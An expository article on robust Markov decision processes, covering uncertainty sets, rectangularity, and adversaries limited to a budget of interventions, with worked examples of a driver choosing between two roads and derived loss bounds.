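# Robust Markov decision processes with an adversary limited in when, or how often, it may act

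## What does an ordinary robust MDP let its adversary do, and when?

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for planning a sequence of decisions when the planner knows only roughly how the world will respond. Within stated bounds, an imaginary adversary sets the probabilities of what happens next to make the outcome as bad as possible for the planner, who looks for the policy with the best worst case. In the ordinary version, the adversary may act at every step. This keeps the mathematics tractable but tends to produce overly cautious policies, so researchers have also studied adversaries that may act only a few times, only at intervals, or only by small changes. These models deal with disturbances that occur while a policy is in use, not with corruption of the data from which an agent learns its policy.

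### Markov decision processes

The underlying model, the Markov decision process (MDP), dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing an inventory. At each step, an agent is in one of finitely many states $s$ and picks one of finitely many actions $a$. The environment then moves to the next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. For a shopkeeper, the state might be the stock on the shelf, the action the size of today's order, and the reward the day's revenue minus costs. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

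A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy applies the same rule every time the agent is in a given state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far. Either kind may randomise. The usual yardstick is the expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward collected at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at each step, that the process stops for good. The value $v(s)$ of a state is the return the agent can expect when it starts there, and the best attainable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

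$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

The value of a state is what its best action yields now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess at $v$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Choosing a maximising action in every state then gives an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. An agent in an ordinary MDP therefore gains nothing from memory or randomising, but both become useful once there is an adversary.

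### The uncertainty set and the worst case

All of this assumes that the agent knows $P$. In practice, the agent has only an estimate from limited data. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that returns depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy tuned to the estimate may do badly under probabilities close to it. The remedy is to keep the estimate as a nominal model (the transition probabilities and rewards that hold when nothing interferes) and surround it with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of alternatives, such as every $P$ whose entries are all within $\epsilon$ of the estimate. Rewards can be uncertain too, but that case is easier, and most of the theory concerns transitions.

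The agent then solves a max-min problem:

$$V_{\text{rob}}=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary, knowing that policy, picks the member of $\mathcal{P}$ that minimizes the agent's return. $V_{\text{rob}}$ is the highest return the agent can guarantee. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the nominal model, $V_{\text{rob}}$ is at most $V_0$, the best return under that model. Once $\mathcal{P}$ is fixed, an ordinary robust MDP treats the nominal model like any other member, and the adversary never has to go back to it.

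For an arbitrary uncertainty set, this problem is very hard even when the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors in which a single state pays 1 at every visit and the adversary, moving the agent along the links of a graph, tries to keep it away from that state. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities of moving into each state to sum to one, as those of moving out do. This rule makes the problem hard because it ties the states together. Under it, the adversary's best possible choice is a round trip that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore means deciding whether the graph contains such a tour, which is a standard NP-hard problem, one for which nobody knows a fast general method.

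### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity removes such ties. An uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ is state-action rectangular (sa-rectangular) if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently, which makes $\mathcal{P}$ a Cartesian product, $\mathcal{P}=\times_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$. It is state-rectangular (s-rectangular) if the choices at different states are independent but those for different actions at the same state may constrain each other, so that $\mathcal{P}=\times_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

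An example adapted from the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, shows the difference. Suppose the adversary can choose any success probability between 0.1 and 0.4 for one action in a state. If a second action in that state must succeed exactly twice as often, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but no longer sa-rectangular. If a probability in another state must also match the first action's, the set is not rectangular at all.

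With an sa-rectangular set, the Bellman equation needs only one extra minimisation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

With an s-rectangular set the agent chooses a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each action, and the adversary answers with transition probabilities for all the actions at once:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_{s}}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'|a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

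In both equations, the adversary minimises separately at every state. The result is a true worst case only if a single member of $\mathcal{P}$ achieves all those minima. A product set always contains such a member, since it includes every combination of local choices. Without the product structure, the equation can understate what the agent can guarantee. For example, suppose one parameter $p$ governs the transitions out of two states, and the adversary would prefer $p=1$ at the first and $p=0$ at the second. The equation uses both values, though no member of $\mathcal{P}$ does. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the two rectangular families are the only ones for which this state-by-state method works whatever the rewards.

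The robust equation can be solved by the same repeated passes as the ordinary one, and the error again shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ each time. The amount of computation per pass depends on the inner minimum. If every transition probability has its own interval, finding the adversary's best choice takes little more than a sort. The adversary gives each next state its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability among the next states, up to their upper bounds, starting with the state of lowest value. Convexity (any mixture of two members of the set is also a member) also affects the speed. Suilen and colleagues list policy evaluation as polynomial-time for convex rectangular sets and NP-hard for non-convex ones, even sa-rectangular ones.

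### Who moves first

The two forms of rectangularity correspond to different orders of play within a step. In the sa-rectangular model, the adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action. In the s-rectangular model, it sees the state but must choose before seeing the action. The adversary knows the policy in both models, so the order matters only when the agent randomises.

Another example from Suilen and colleagues shows that the difference can be large. Action $a$ gives a reward of 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, while action $b$ gives 100 with probability $x$ and 50 otherwise. The adversary picks $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If it sees the action first, it picks $x=0.9$ for $a$ and $x=0.1$ for $b$, so the agent expects 55 either way. If it must pick $x$ without seeing the action, the agent can choose each action with probability 0.5 and expect 75 whatever $x$ is. An agent that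 always played $a$ would still expect only 55, because an adversary that knows the policy could predict the action. This is why optimal policies for s-rectangular sets may have to randomise, while sa-rectangular sets always have an optimal policy that does not.

### A fixed worst case is as bad as a varying one

The adversary may pick $P$ once, before the run, or pick again at every step. The literature calls these the static and the dynamic model. Under rectangularity, the dynamic adversary can do no more harm to a stationary policy than the static one, even though it can react to the whole history. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, credit the result for sa-rectangular sets to a 2005 lemma of Iyengar's, and Grand-Clément's notes give the fullest statement.

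If the agent's stationary policy is held fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the agent's states (or state-action pairs, if the adversary sees the action), its actions are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$ or $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, and its reward is the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so the adversary has an optimal strategy that makes the same choice every time it visits a given state. Because $\mathcal{P}$ is a product set, these choices together form a single member of $\mathcal{P}$, which a static adversary could have picked at the outset.

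This holds for both kinds of rectangular set, under the mild condition that the set is compact (closed and bounded). If the agent may use memory, the result depends on the kind of set. For sa-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that the static and dynamic adversaries still hold the agent to the same guaranteed return, and that a stationary policy achieves it. For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy is still the best reply to the dynamic adversary, but the two guaranteed returns are certain to be equal only if the set is also convex.

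One of Grand-Clément's examples shows that when the uncertainty set is not convex, a static adversary, which must choose once, can be weaker than one that chooses afresh before each move. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state that pays 1 and the other to a bad state that pays nothing, after which the agent returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains just two possibilities, that the first action is the right one or that the second is. If the adversary chooses afresh before each move, the agent can do no better than guess at random every time, for a return of $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma^2))$, or about 2.37 when $\gamma=0.9$. If the adversary is static, the agent guesses in the first round, sees which state it reaches, and picks correctly from then on, for a return of about 4.29. Adding all mixtures of the two possibilities makes the set convex and the two returns equal,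 because the static adversary can now choose the even mixture, under which both actions lead to the good state half the time and the agent has nothing to learn.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion after surveying 36 combinations of what each side may remember, the shape of the set, and whether the agent may randomise. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value in 31 of them. In all five failures, the agent could benefit from learning how the adversary behaves. Three of the five occur when the agent is not allowed to randomise, and making the set convex does not fix those.

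One limit of the equivalence is that the policy must be stationary in the same states over which the set is rectangular. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a four-step counterexample for constrained problems, where the agent must also secure enough of a second quantity, utility, and keeps a tally of what it still needs. The agent goes left or right with equal probability, and both routes lead to a middle state, which is followed by X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise. An agent that went left collects half a unit of utility at X. An agent that went right already has half a unit and collects another half at Y. If $p$ must be the same for both, the expected utility is 0.5 for every $p$. If $p$ can range from 0.2 to 0.8, an adversary that can consult the tally sets it to 0.2 after a left turn and 0.8 after a right turn, which lowers the expected utility to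 0.35. In any model whose policy keeps a running tally, "fixed" therefore has to mean fixed for each combination of state and tally.

The equivalence also requires rectangularity, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. There are two states and no decisions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The adversary must choose a single destination for both states, or a lottery between the two destinations, before it learns where the agent is. By alternating destinations, it keeps the agent moving and the return at zero. If it must use the same lottery for the whole run, the agent collects at least 4.98 at $\gamma=0.9$, about half of the maximum of 10. If the set is replaced by its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it, the adversary can again hold the return at zero with a fixed choice that sends the agent from each state to the other.

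### Why this adversary is too strong

The usual complaint against rectangular models is that they are too conservative, because they prepare the agent for conditions that will never arise. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Each combination of mass and length gives one set of transition probabilities, and together these span the uncertainty set. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose a mass and length at every step regardless of the previous ones, so a controller built for that adversary must cope with a bob that is heavy at one step and light at the next.

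The equivalence of static and dynamic adversaries does not answer the complaint, because even a static adversary can make the pendulum's mass change during a swing. It fixes a table with an entry for every state, and the entries need not agree on one mass or length. The table may pair a heavy bob with the upswing and a light one with the downswing, so the mass changes as the pendulum moves between states. Since one fixed table can already be as bad for the agent as any sequence of tables, merely forbidding the adversary to revise its table would not help the agent.

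The worst case can also be too pessimistic over time. Suppose a machine's daily chance of breaking down is somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent. Either figure may be plausible for a given day, but the worst case is 20 per cent every day for as long as the machine runs, and the agent buys spare parts accordingly. Wang and colleagues describe choosing an adversary as a balance, because one that is too weak misses changes the agent will meet in deployment and one that is too strong makes the agent impractically cautious.

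One response is to give up rectangularity and couple the states, so that the pendulum has the same mass in every state. The hardness results above apply to such sets in general. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that some non-rectangular sets still allow state-by-state computation if rewards do not depend on the next state. However, each of these sets has a rectangular counterpart with the same worst-case returns, so using the non-rectangular set does not reduce pessimism.

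Limiting when the adversary may act is another way to address this problem. An intervention is a step at which the adversary makes the environment depart from the nominal model, and an unrestricted adversary is one that may intervene at every step, as in the models above. Most of the limits below restrict or discourage interventions, so that the nominal model governs the other steps, but leave the adversary its full choice when it intervenes. A rate limit instead lets the adversary act at every step, but only by small amounts.

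| Limit | Rule for the adversary | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | At most $k$ interventions in one run | A courier plans for no more than two road closures in a day |
| Spacing | A minimum number of steps between interventions | A pump, once repaired, runs for at least a month before it can fail again |
| Rate | Parameters move by at most $L$ from one step to the next | Traffic in a busy town thickens gradually over the morning |
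| Price | Each intervention costs the adversary $c$ | A rival shop loses money every time it undercuts a competitor |
| Random activation | Interventions are possible only at steps that chance selects | Gusts hit a cyclist at unpredictable moments, each from the worst direction |

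## How is the best policy computed when the adversary may act only k times?

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, gave the adversary a count budget of $k$ interventions for the whole run. They showed that this limit adds little computation, provided that the agent learns of each intervention after it happens. Limits that link the steps of a run usually make a robust MDP hard to solve, and this one links them because each intervention leaves the adversary with one fewer for later steps. The model is an ordinary MDP when $k=0$, and the adversary is unrestricted when $k$ equals the number of steps.

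In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke trace the idea of a budget to the optimisation researchers Bertsimas and Sim, who guarded against a limited number of wrong parameters instead of all of them at once. In AI planning, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant proposed in *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004) that a plan should withstand up to $n$ faults during execution.

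In each step of the 2012 model, the agent sees the state and picks an action. The adversary sees both and either keeps the nominal model or, if it has any budget left, replaces it with another member of the uncertainty set. The next state is then drawn at random from the resulting model, and the agent learns whether the adversary intervened.

The budget limits the number of steps at which the adversary acts, so the same state can behave abnormally on one visit and normally on the next. The limit applies to every run, not just on average, but the adversary can choose when to act based on how the run unfolds. For example, if $k=1$ and an action leads by chance to one of two states, the adversary can wait to see which state the agent reaches and intervene there. Mannor and colleagues contrast this adaptive adversary with one that must choose where to intervene before the run, which poses a much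 harder computational problem.

The agent can tell that the adversary has intervened from an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a crash in the stock market. It can also infer an intervention from an unlikely outcome, such as a crowd that a shop's normal trade would almost never produce. Because normal trade might occasionally produce one, Mannor and colleagues suggest counting every such crowd as an intervention and adding one or two to the budget to compensate. Grand-Clément regards the assumption that the agent can detect interventions as a significant departure from ordinary robust MDPs, in which the agent sees only states and its own actions.

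### Why the agent has to keep count

A driver makes six trips and chooses a road for each. The fast road gives a reward of 10, or 0 if the adversary strikes on that trip. The safe road always gives 6, so the adversary never strikes there. Every trip starts from the same depot, so there is only one state.

Suppose two trips remain. If the adversary has no strikes left, the driver should take the fast road twice and collect 20. If it has one left, two fast trips guarantee only 10, while two safe trips guarantee 12. The best road differs even though the state and the number of trips remaining are the same, so an optimal policy must also depend on how many strikes the adversary has left.

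The ordinary robust Bellman equation fails here for a related reason. It minimises at each step separately, so it assumes the adversary strikes on every fast trip, although with $k=1$ the adversary can strike only once. The equation therefore values each trip at 6, for a total of 36.

The solution is to add the remaining budget $d$ to the state. The pair $(s,d)$ is an augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with whatever the players must remember about the adversary's limit. A single number is enough because what the adversary may do next depends only on how many times it has already intervened, not on when or where it did so or how much damage it caused.

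Other limits can require far more memory. If the adversary could act at most once in each state, the players would have to remember every state where it had already acted, and 20 states would give more than a million possible records. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016), in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, later extended the method to a wider family of limits that require only a short record.

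### The recursion

Let $T$ be the number of steps in the run, and let $v_t(s,d)$ be the highest total reward that the agent can guarantee from step $t$ to the end, starting in state $s$ when the adversary has $d$ interventions left. Write $(\bar p,\bar r)$ for the nominal transition probabilities and rewards, and $\mathcal{U}_s$ for the set of alternatives $(p,r)$ open to the adversary in state $s$. For any action $a$ and any pair $(p,r)$, define

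$$q_t(s,a,d;p,r)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

This is the reward for the current step plus the expected guarantee from the next state onwards, if the adversary then has $d$ interventions left. After the last step there is nothing more to earn, so $v_{T+1}(s,d)=0$ everywhere. When the budget is exhausted, the agent faces an ordinary MDP:

$$v_t(s,0)=\max_a\ q_t(s,a,0;\bar p,\bar r).$$

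While some budget remains, that is for $d\ge 1$,

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Big\{\,q_t(s,a,d;\bar p,\bar r),\ \ \min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}q_t(s,a,d-1;p,r)\Big\}.$$

The first term in the braces is the agent's expected return if the adversary does not intervene now, so the nominal model applies and the adversary keeps all $d$ interventions. The second is the expected return if the adversary intervenes now in the most harmful way and has $d-1$ interventions left. The adversary chooses the smaller of the two, and the agent picks the action that makes this minimum as large as possible.

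An intervention used now is unavailable later, so the adversary compares the harm it can do at the current step with what the same intervention could achieve later. An unrestricted adversary would consider only the harm at the current step. Both terms already include these later effects, because $v_{t+1}$ accounts for everything that can still happen.

The value $v_t(s,d)$ never increases as $d$ grows, because the adversary can leave extra interventions unused. This is why the formula works even though $\mathcal{U}_s$ usually includes the nominal model. Choosing the nominal model in the second term would use up an intervention without changing anything, and the adversary could always do at least as well by not intervening.

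### The six trips worked through

With one state and two roads, the recursion reduces to a few sums. Let $v(n,d)$ be the guaranteed total when $n$ trips and $d$ strikes remain. Without strikes the driver always goes fast, so $v(n,0)=10n$. Otherwise

$$v(n,d)=\max\big\{\,6+v(n-1,d),\ \ \min\{10+v(n-1,d),\ 0+v(n-1,d-1)\}\,\big\}.$$

For one remaining strike, the calculation starts from the last trip and works back to the first:

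| Trips left | Safe road | Fast road, adversary waits | Fast road, adversary strikes | Fast road guarantees | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | Safe, 6 |
| 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 | Safe, 12 |
| 3 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 | Fast, 20 |
| 4 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 | Fast, 30 |
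| 5 | 6 + 30 = 36 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 | Fast, 40 |
| 6 | 6 + 40 = 46 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 | Fast, 50 |

The last column supplies the values needed for two remaining strikes, and those in turn supply the values for three:

| Trips left | No strikes left | One left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, fast | 6, safe | 6, safe | 6, safe |
| 2 | 20, fast | 12, safe | 12, safe | 12, safe |
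| 3 | 30, fast | 20, fast | 18, safe | 18, safe |
| 4 | 40, fast | 30, fast | 24, safe | 24, safe |
| 5 | 50, fast | 40, fast | 30, either | 30, safe |
| 6 | 60, fast | 50, fast | 40, fast | 36, safe |

The guarantees for the whole run, shown in the bottom row, are 60, 50, 40 and 36 for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The guarantee against an unrestricted adversary is also 36, so in a run this short a fourth strike would not lower it further.

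With one strike left, the driver takes the fast road while at least three trips remain and the safe road after that. The safe road protects against a strike but loses 4 per trip, the difference between 10 and 6. The driver would need that protection on every remaining trip, because the adversary keeps an unused strike. Taking the fast road throughout loses at most 10, from the one strike. Taking the safe road loses 8 over the last two trips, which is less than 10, but 12 over the last three.

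The same comparison gives every entry in the table. With $n$ trips and $d$ strikes left, the driver gives up $4n$ of a possible $10n$ by always taking the safe road and loses $10d$ by always taking the fast one, so $v(n,d)$ is the larger of $6n$ and $10(n-d)$ as long as $d$ is at most $n$. The fast road becomes worthwhile at 3 trips if one strike is left, at 5 if two are left (where the roads tie), and at 8 if three are left. A budget of three strikes is therefore as bad as no limit for a driver with six trips left, but not for one with eight.

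An adversary with one strike also has a deadline for using it. With four or more trips left, it does equally well by striking or waiting. With three left, it has to strike, because that holds the driver to 20 for the rest of the run, while waiting would allow 22. If it waits, the driver then switches to the safe road and finishes with 52, from four fast trips and two safe ones.

When the adversary has a budget of two strikes, the driver takes the fast road on the first trip. If the adversary strikes, only one strike remains for the last five trips, so the driver stays on the fast road. If it doesn't, both strikes remain for those five trips, and the safe road is now just as good as the fast one. The fast road is therefore more attractive after a strike than after a trip without one. Someone learning about an unfamiliar road would draw the opposite conclusion, because a strike would suggest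 more to come, but this driver knows how many strikes there can be.

Keeping count does not always raise the guarantee for the whole run. A driver with six trips who faces one strike is also guaranteed 50 by always going fast. Switching to the safe road later adds to the total only if the adversary has missed its best chances to strike. With a small change to the example, however, keeping count does raise the guarantee. Suppose there are three trips and one strike, the safe road is closed for the first trip, and a strike on that trip still leaves the driver with 4. If the adversary strikes on the first trip, a driver who keeps count goes fast on the other two, for a total of 24. Otherwise, the driver takes the safe road twice, for a total of 22, which is the guarantee. The best fixed plan that does not react to strikes is to go fast throughout, which guarantees 20. Choosing between fixed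 plans at random raises that only to 20.8.

None of these policies randomises, because the adversary sees which road the driver has taken. If the adversary had to decide before seeing the road, as in s-rectangular models, randomising would help. With two trips and one strike left, a driver who took the fast road with probability 0.4 would guarantee 13.6 instead of 12, because the adversary would sometimes waste its strike on the safe road.

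### The algorithm and its running time

The general method is backward induction, the procedure that produced the tables:

1. Set $v_{T+1}(s,d)=0$ for every state $s$ and every $d$ from 0 to $k$.
2. Take the steps in reverse order, from $T$ down to 1. For every $s$, $d$ and $a$, compute the value of the action if the adversary holds back. If $d\ge1$, compute its value if the adversary intervenes as well, and keep the smaller of the two.
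3. For every $s$ and $d$, record the action with the largest result, and use that result as $v_t(s,d)$.

All the optimisation happens before the run and produces a table of actions indexed by step, state and remaining budget $d$. The agent starts with $d=k$, looks up its action at each step, and subtracts one from $d$ whenever it observes an intervention.

Mannor and colleagues give the running time as

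$$O\big(T\,D\,|S|\,|A|\,(|S|+M)\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $D$ is the paper's symbol for the count budget $k$, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The algorithm visits $T D |S||A|$ combinations, plus those with $d=0$, which add one more level. The bracket is the work for each combination. Calculating the nominal value requires a sum over the $|S|$ possible next states, and $M$ is the most work that a single minimisation over $\mathcal{U}_s$ can take. The big O omits constant factors.

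For example, a run of 100 steps with 50 states, 5 actions and a budget of 3 has four levels of $d$, so the algorithm calculates 100,000 nominal values, each a sum over 50 next states. It also performs 75,000 minimisations, since the level $d=0$ needs none. A computer can do the sums almost instantly, and the minimisations are also quick for simple uncertainty sets such as intervals.

An unrestricted adversary would require 25,000 minimisations over the same 100 steps, so each unit of budget adds about as much computation as solving the ordinary robust problem once. The total is bounded in a run of fixed length $T$, because a budget larger than $T$ has the same effect as a budget of $T$. If $M$ is polynomial in the size of the problem, so is the total computation.

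A cap can make a problem manageable. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* considers faults that occur with known probabilities, without an adversary. Allowing for these faults greatly increases the number of states a plan can reach, which badly slows standard planning algorithms. The paper proposes planning for a bounded number of faults and replanning throughout the run.

### The same problem as a game

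The proof that the recursion is correct treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the agent and the adversary. The game is played on $k+1$ copies of the state space, one for each value of $d$ from $k$ down to 0. The agent starts in the copy for $d=k$ and stays in it until the adversary intervenes. Each intervention moves the game to the copy with the next lower value of $d$. In the copy for $d=0$, the adversary can no longer act, so the nominal model governs the rest of the run.

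The players take turns, so each step of the original problem becomes two moves. At a position $(s,d)$ the agent chooses an action $a$, which always leads to the position $(s,d,a)$, where the adversary moves. If the adversary keeps the nominal model, the next position is $(s',d)$, with $s'$ drawn from the nominal probabilities. If it intervenes, it selects a pair $(p,r)$ and the next position is $(s',d-1)$, with $s'$ drawn from $p$. With 50 states, 5 actions and a budget of 3, the agent moves at 200 positions and the adversary at 1,000.

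Mannor and colleagues then check that the two rules in the recursion are best replies to each other. With the adversary's rule fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP on the stacked states, and the recursion's actions are optimal in it. With the agent's rule fixed, the adversary also faces an ordinary MDP and cannot improve on taking the smaller term each time. Neither side can gain by changing its rule alone, so the two rules form a Nash equilibrium. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the value at this equilibrium is the most the agent can guarantee.

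Recent work on teams of learning agents uses the same counter but optimizes only the team's policy. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a 2023 definition by Yuan and colleagues in which an attacker may replace the team's chosen actions at most $K$ times. The attacker's rule depends on the state, the team's actions and the number of attacks left. Because that rule is fixed, the team again has a standard planning problem, except that each member sees only part of the situation.

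The theory of rectangular models still applies to the stack. In the original state space, what the adversary may do in one state depends on what it has done in others, but in the augmented space its options at $(s,d,a)$ are the same regardless of history. The count-limited problem is therefore an ordinary sa-rectangular robust MDP with more states, so the agent has a deterministic optimal policy and the adversary can follow a fixed table with an entry for each $(s,d,a)$.

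The adversary's options at $(s,d,a)$ are the nominal model with the budget intact, which is an isolated point, and a separate set of alternatives that each use one intervention. Together they do not form a convex set, even if the alternatives do by themselves. This is not an obstacle, because the adversary need only find the minimum of each part and compare the two. Grand-Clément also points out that the existence of an optimal policy does not depend on convexity here.

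### Runs with no last step

When a run has no natural end and rewards are discounted, the budget carries over unchanged: the adversary may intervene at most $k$ times in the whole infinite run. With no last step to count back from, the guaranteed values must satisfy a fixed-point equation like Bellman's. For $d\ge1$,

$$v(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Big\{\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'|s,a)\,v(s',d),\ \ \min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s',d-1)\Big]\Big\},$$

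and for $d=0$ only the first term remains. Repeated passes solve the equation, as they do for an ordinary MDP. (Grand-Clément writes the same equation for the two-move game, discounting each move by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ so that a full step is discounted by $\gamma$.)

Since $d$ never increases during play, one can also solve the copies one at a time, starting with $d=0$. The values for $d=0$ are those of the nominal MDP. Once they are known, the second term for $d=1$ is a fixed number for each state and action, and the adversary only has to decide when to act. The same holds for each higher value of $d$. This method does the inner minimisation only once for each state, action and value of $d$, whereas the usual method for an unrestricted adversary repeats it on every pass.

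The equation no longer depends on time, so the agent's best action depends only on $s$ and $d$. The optimal policy is therefore stationary in the augmented state space, but it may not be stationary in the original one, because $d$ may have fallen between two visits to the same state. Grand-Clément describes the count $d$ as a summary statistic, meaning that the policy depends on the past only through this small number.

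The two roads show this too. Let the trips go on for ever with $\gamma=0.9$. The fast road without strikes is worth $10/(1-0.9)=100$, and the safe road is worth 60. With one strike left, the adversary uses it at once, and the driver loses today's pay and has a strike-free future worth $0.9\times100=90$. Each further strike multiplies the value of the fast road by 0.9 again:

| Strikes left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
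|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed return | 100 | 90 | 81 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 60 |
| Best road | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Safe |

With five strikes left, the fast road would guarantee only 59.0, so the driver takes the safe one. The best road changes between four strikes and five, even though the depot is the same in every column and no final trip is approaching. In the six-trip version, the adversary could often wait and still do as much damage. Here, discounting makes the same loss count for less the later it comes, so the adversary uses its strikes on the first fast trips it sees.

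## How much does a count budget improve the guaranteed value?

For the driver with two roads, the guarantee fell with each extra strike until it reached what the driver can secure against an unrestricted adversary, and then it stopped falling. Other problems can produce quite different curves, but the values always come in the same order. Let $V_k$ be the best return the agent can guarantee against $k$ interventions, so that $V_0$ is the best nominal return. If the uncertainty set contains the nominal model, then

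$$V_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ V_k\ \le\ V_{k-1}\ \le\ V_0 .$$

A larger budget cannot raise the guaranteed value, because the adversary may leave interventions unused. The left-hand inequality holds because the agent can ignore the count and follow the ordinary robust policy. That policy guarantees at least $V_{\text{rob}}$ against every sequence of choices from the uncertainty set, including those that depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times.

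The ordering holds when players choose optimally, but it can fail while they are still learning. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) describes an adversary that learns by trial and error to take over five networked hosts. It has five "spread" actions that can gain territory, five "destroy" actions, and five that do nothing. A cap on destroy actions cannot help an optimal adversary. During training, however, the cap removed the destroy actions once the adversary had used up its allowance, so spread actions then made up half of its random choices instead of a third. The capped adversary did better than the uncapped one for more than half of the training.

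The main text of Mannor and colleagues' paper gives no formula for how the guarantee changes with $k$. The two main bounds below are derived here from their recursion and are not published theorems, although closely related results exist for both. A planner who can run the recursion needs neither bound, because solving for a budget of $k$ also gives the guarantee for every smaller budget. The bounds are useful when the model is too large to solve, and they show what the loss depends on.

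### The most that a few interventions can cost

Let $v_0(s)$ be the best nominal return from state $s$, and let $\pi_0$ be the nominal optimal policy. The one-step damage $\Delta$ is the most that a single intervention can take from that return:

$$\Delta=\max_{s}\ \max_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[v_0(s)-r(s,\pi_0(s))-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,\pi_0(s))\,v_0(s')\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the loss to an agent that follows $\pi_0$ if the adversary intervenes once in state $s$ and never again. The maximum covers every state, including those that the agent would never visit under the nominal model. The first bound is

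$$V_0-V_k\ \le\ \Delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1})\ =\ \Delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the proof, the agent plays $\pi_0$ throughout, whatever the adversary does. Let $B_d=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1}$, with $B_0=0$. The claim is that an adversary with $d$ interventions left can reduce this agent's value by at most $\Delta B_d$ from any state.

1. With $d=0$ the nominal model governs the rest of the run, and the agent loses nothing.
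2. Suppose the claim holds for $d-1$, and the adversary makes the first of its $d$ interventions in state $s$. The intervention itself costs at most $\Delta$. In the next state the adversary has $d-1$ interventions left, which cost at most $\Delta B_{d-1}$ as measured there, or $\gamma\Delta B_{d-1}$ as measured at $s$. The total is at most $\Delta+\gamma\Delta B_{d-1}=\Delta B_d$.
3. If the adversary waits before its first intervention, discounting can only shrink the loss.

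Since $\pi_0$ guarantees at least $V_0-\Delta B_k$, the best policy does too. In a run of fixed length without discounting, the same argument gives $V_0-V_k\le k\Delta$ if $\Delta$ is the maximum over steps as well as states.

In the six-trip example $\Delta=10$, so the bound guarantees the driver at least 50, 40 and 30 against one, two and three strikes. The first two figures are exact, but the third is below the true guarantee of 36 because the driver in the proof never switches to the safe road.

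Nothing in the proof requires $\pi_0$ to be optimal. Any fixed policy $\pi$ with nominal return $V^{\pi}$ and one-step damage $\Delta_\pi$, measured against its own nominal values, gives

$$V_k\ \ge\ V^{\pi}-\Delta_\pi\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

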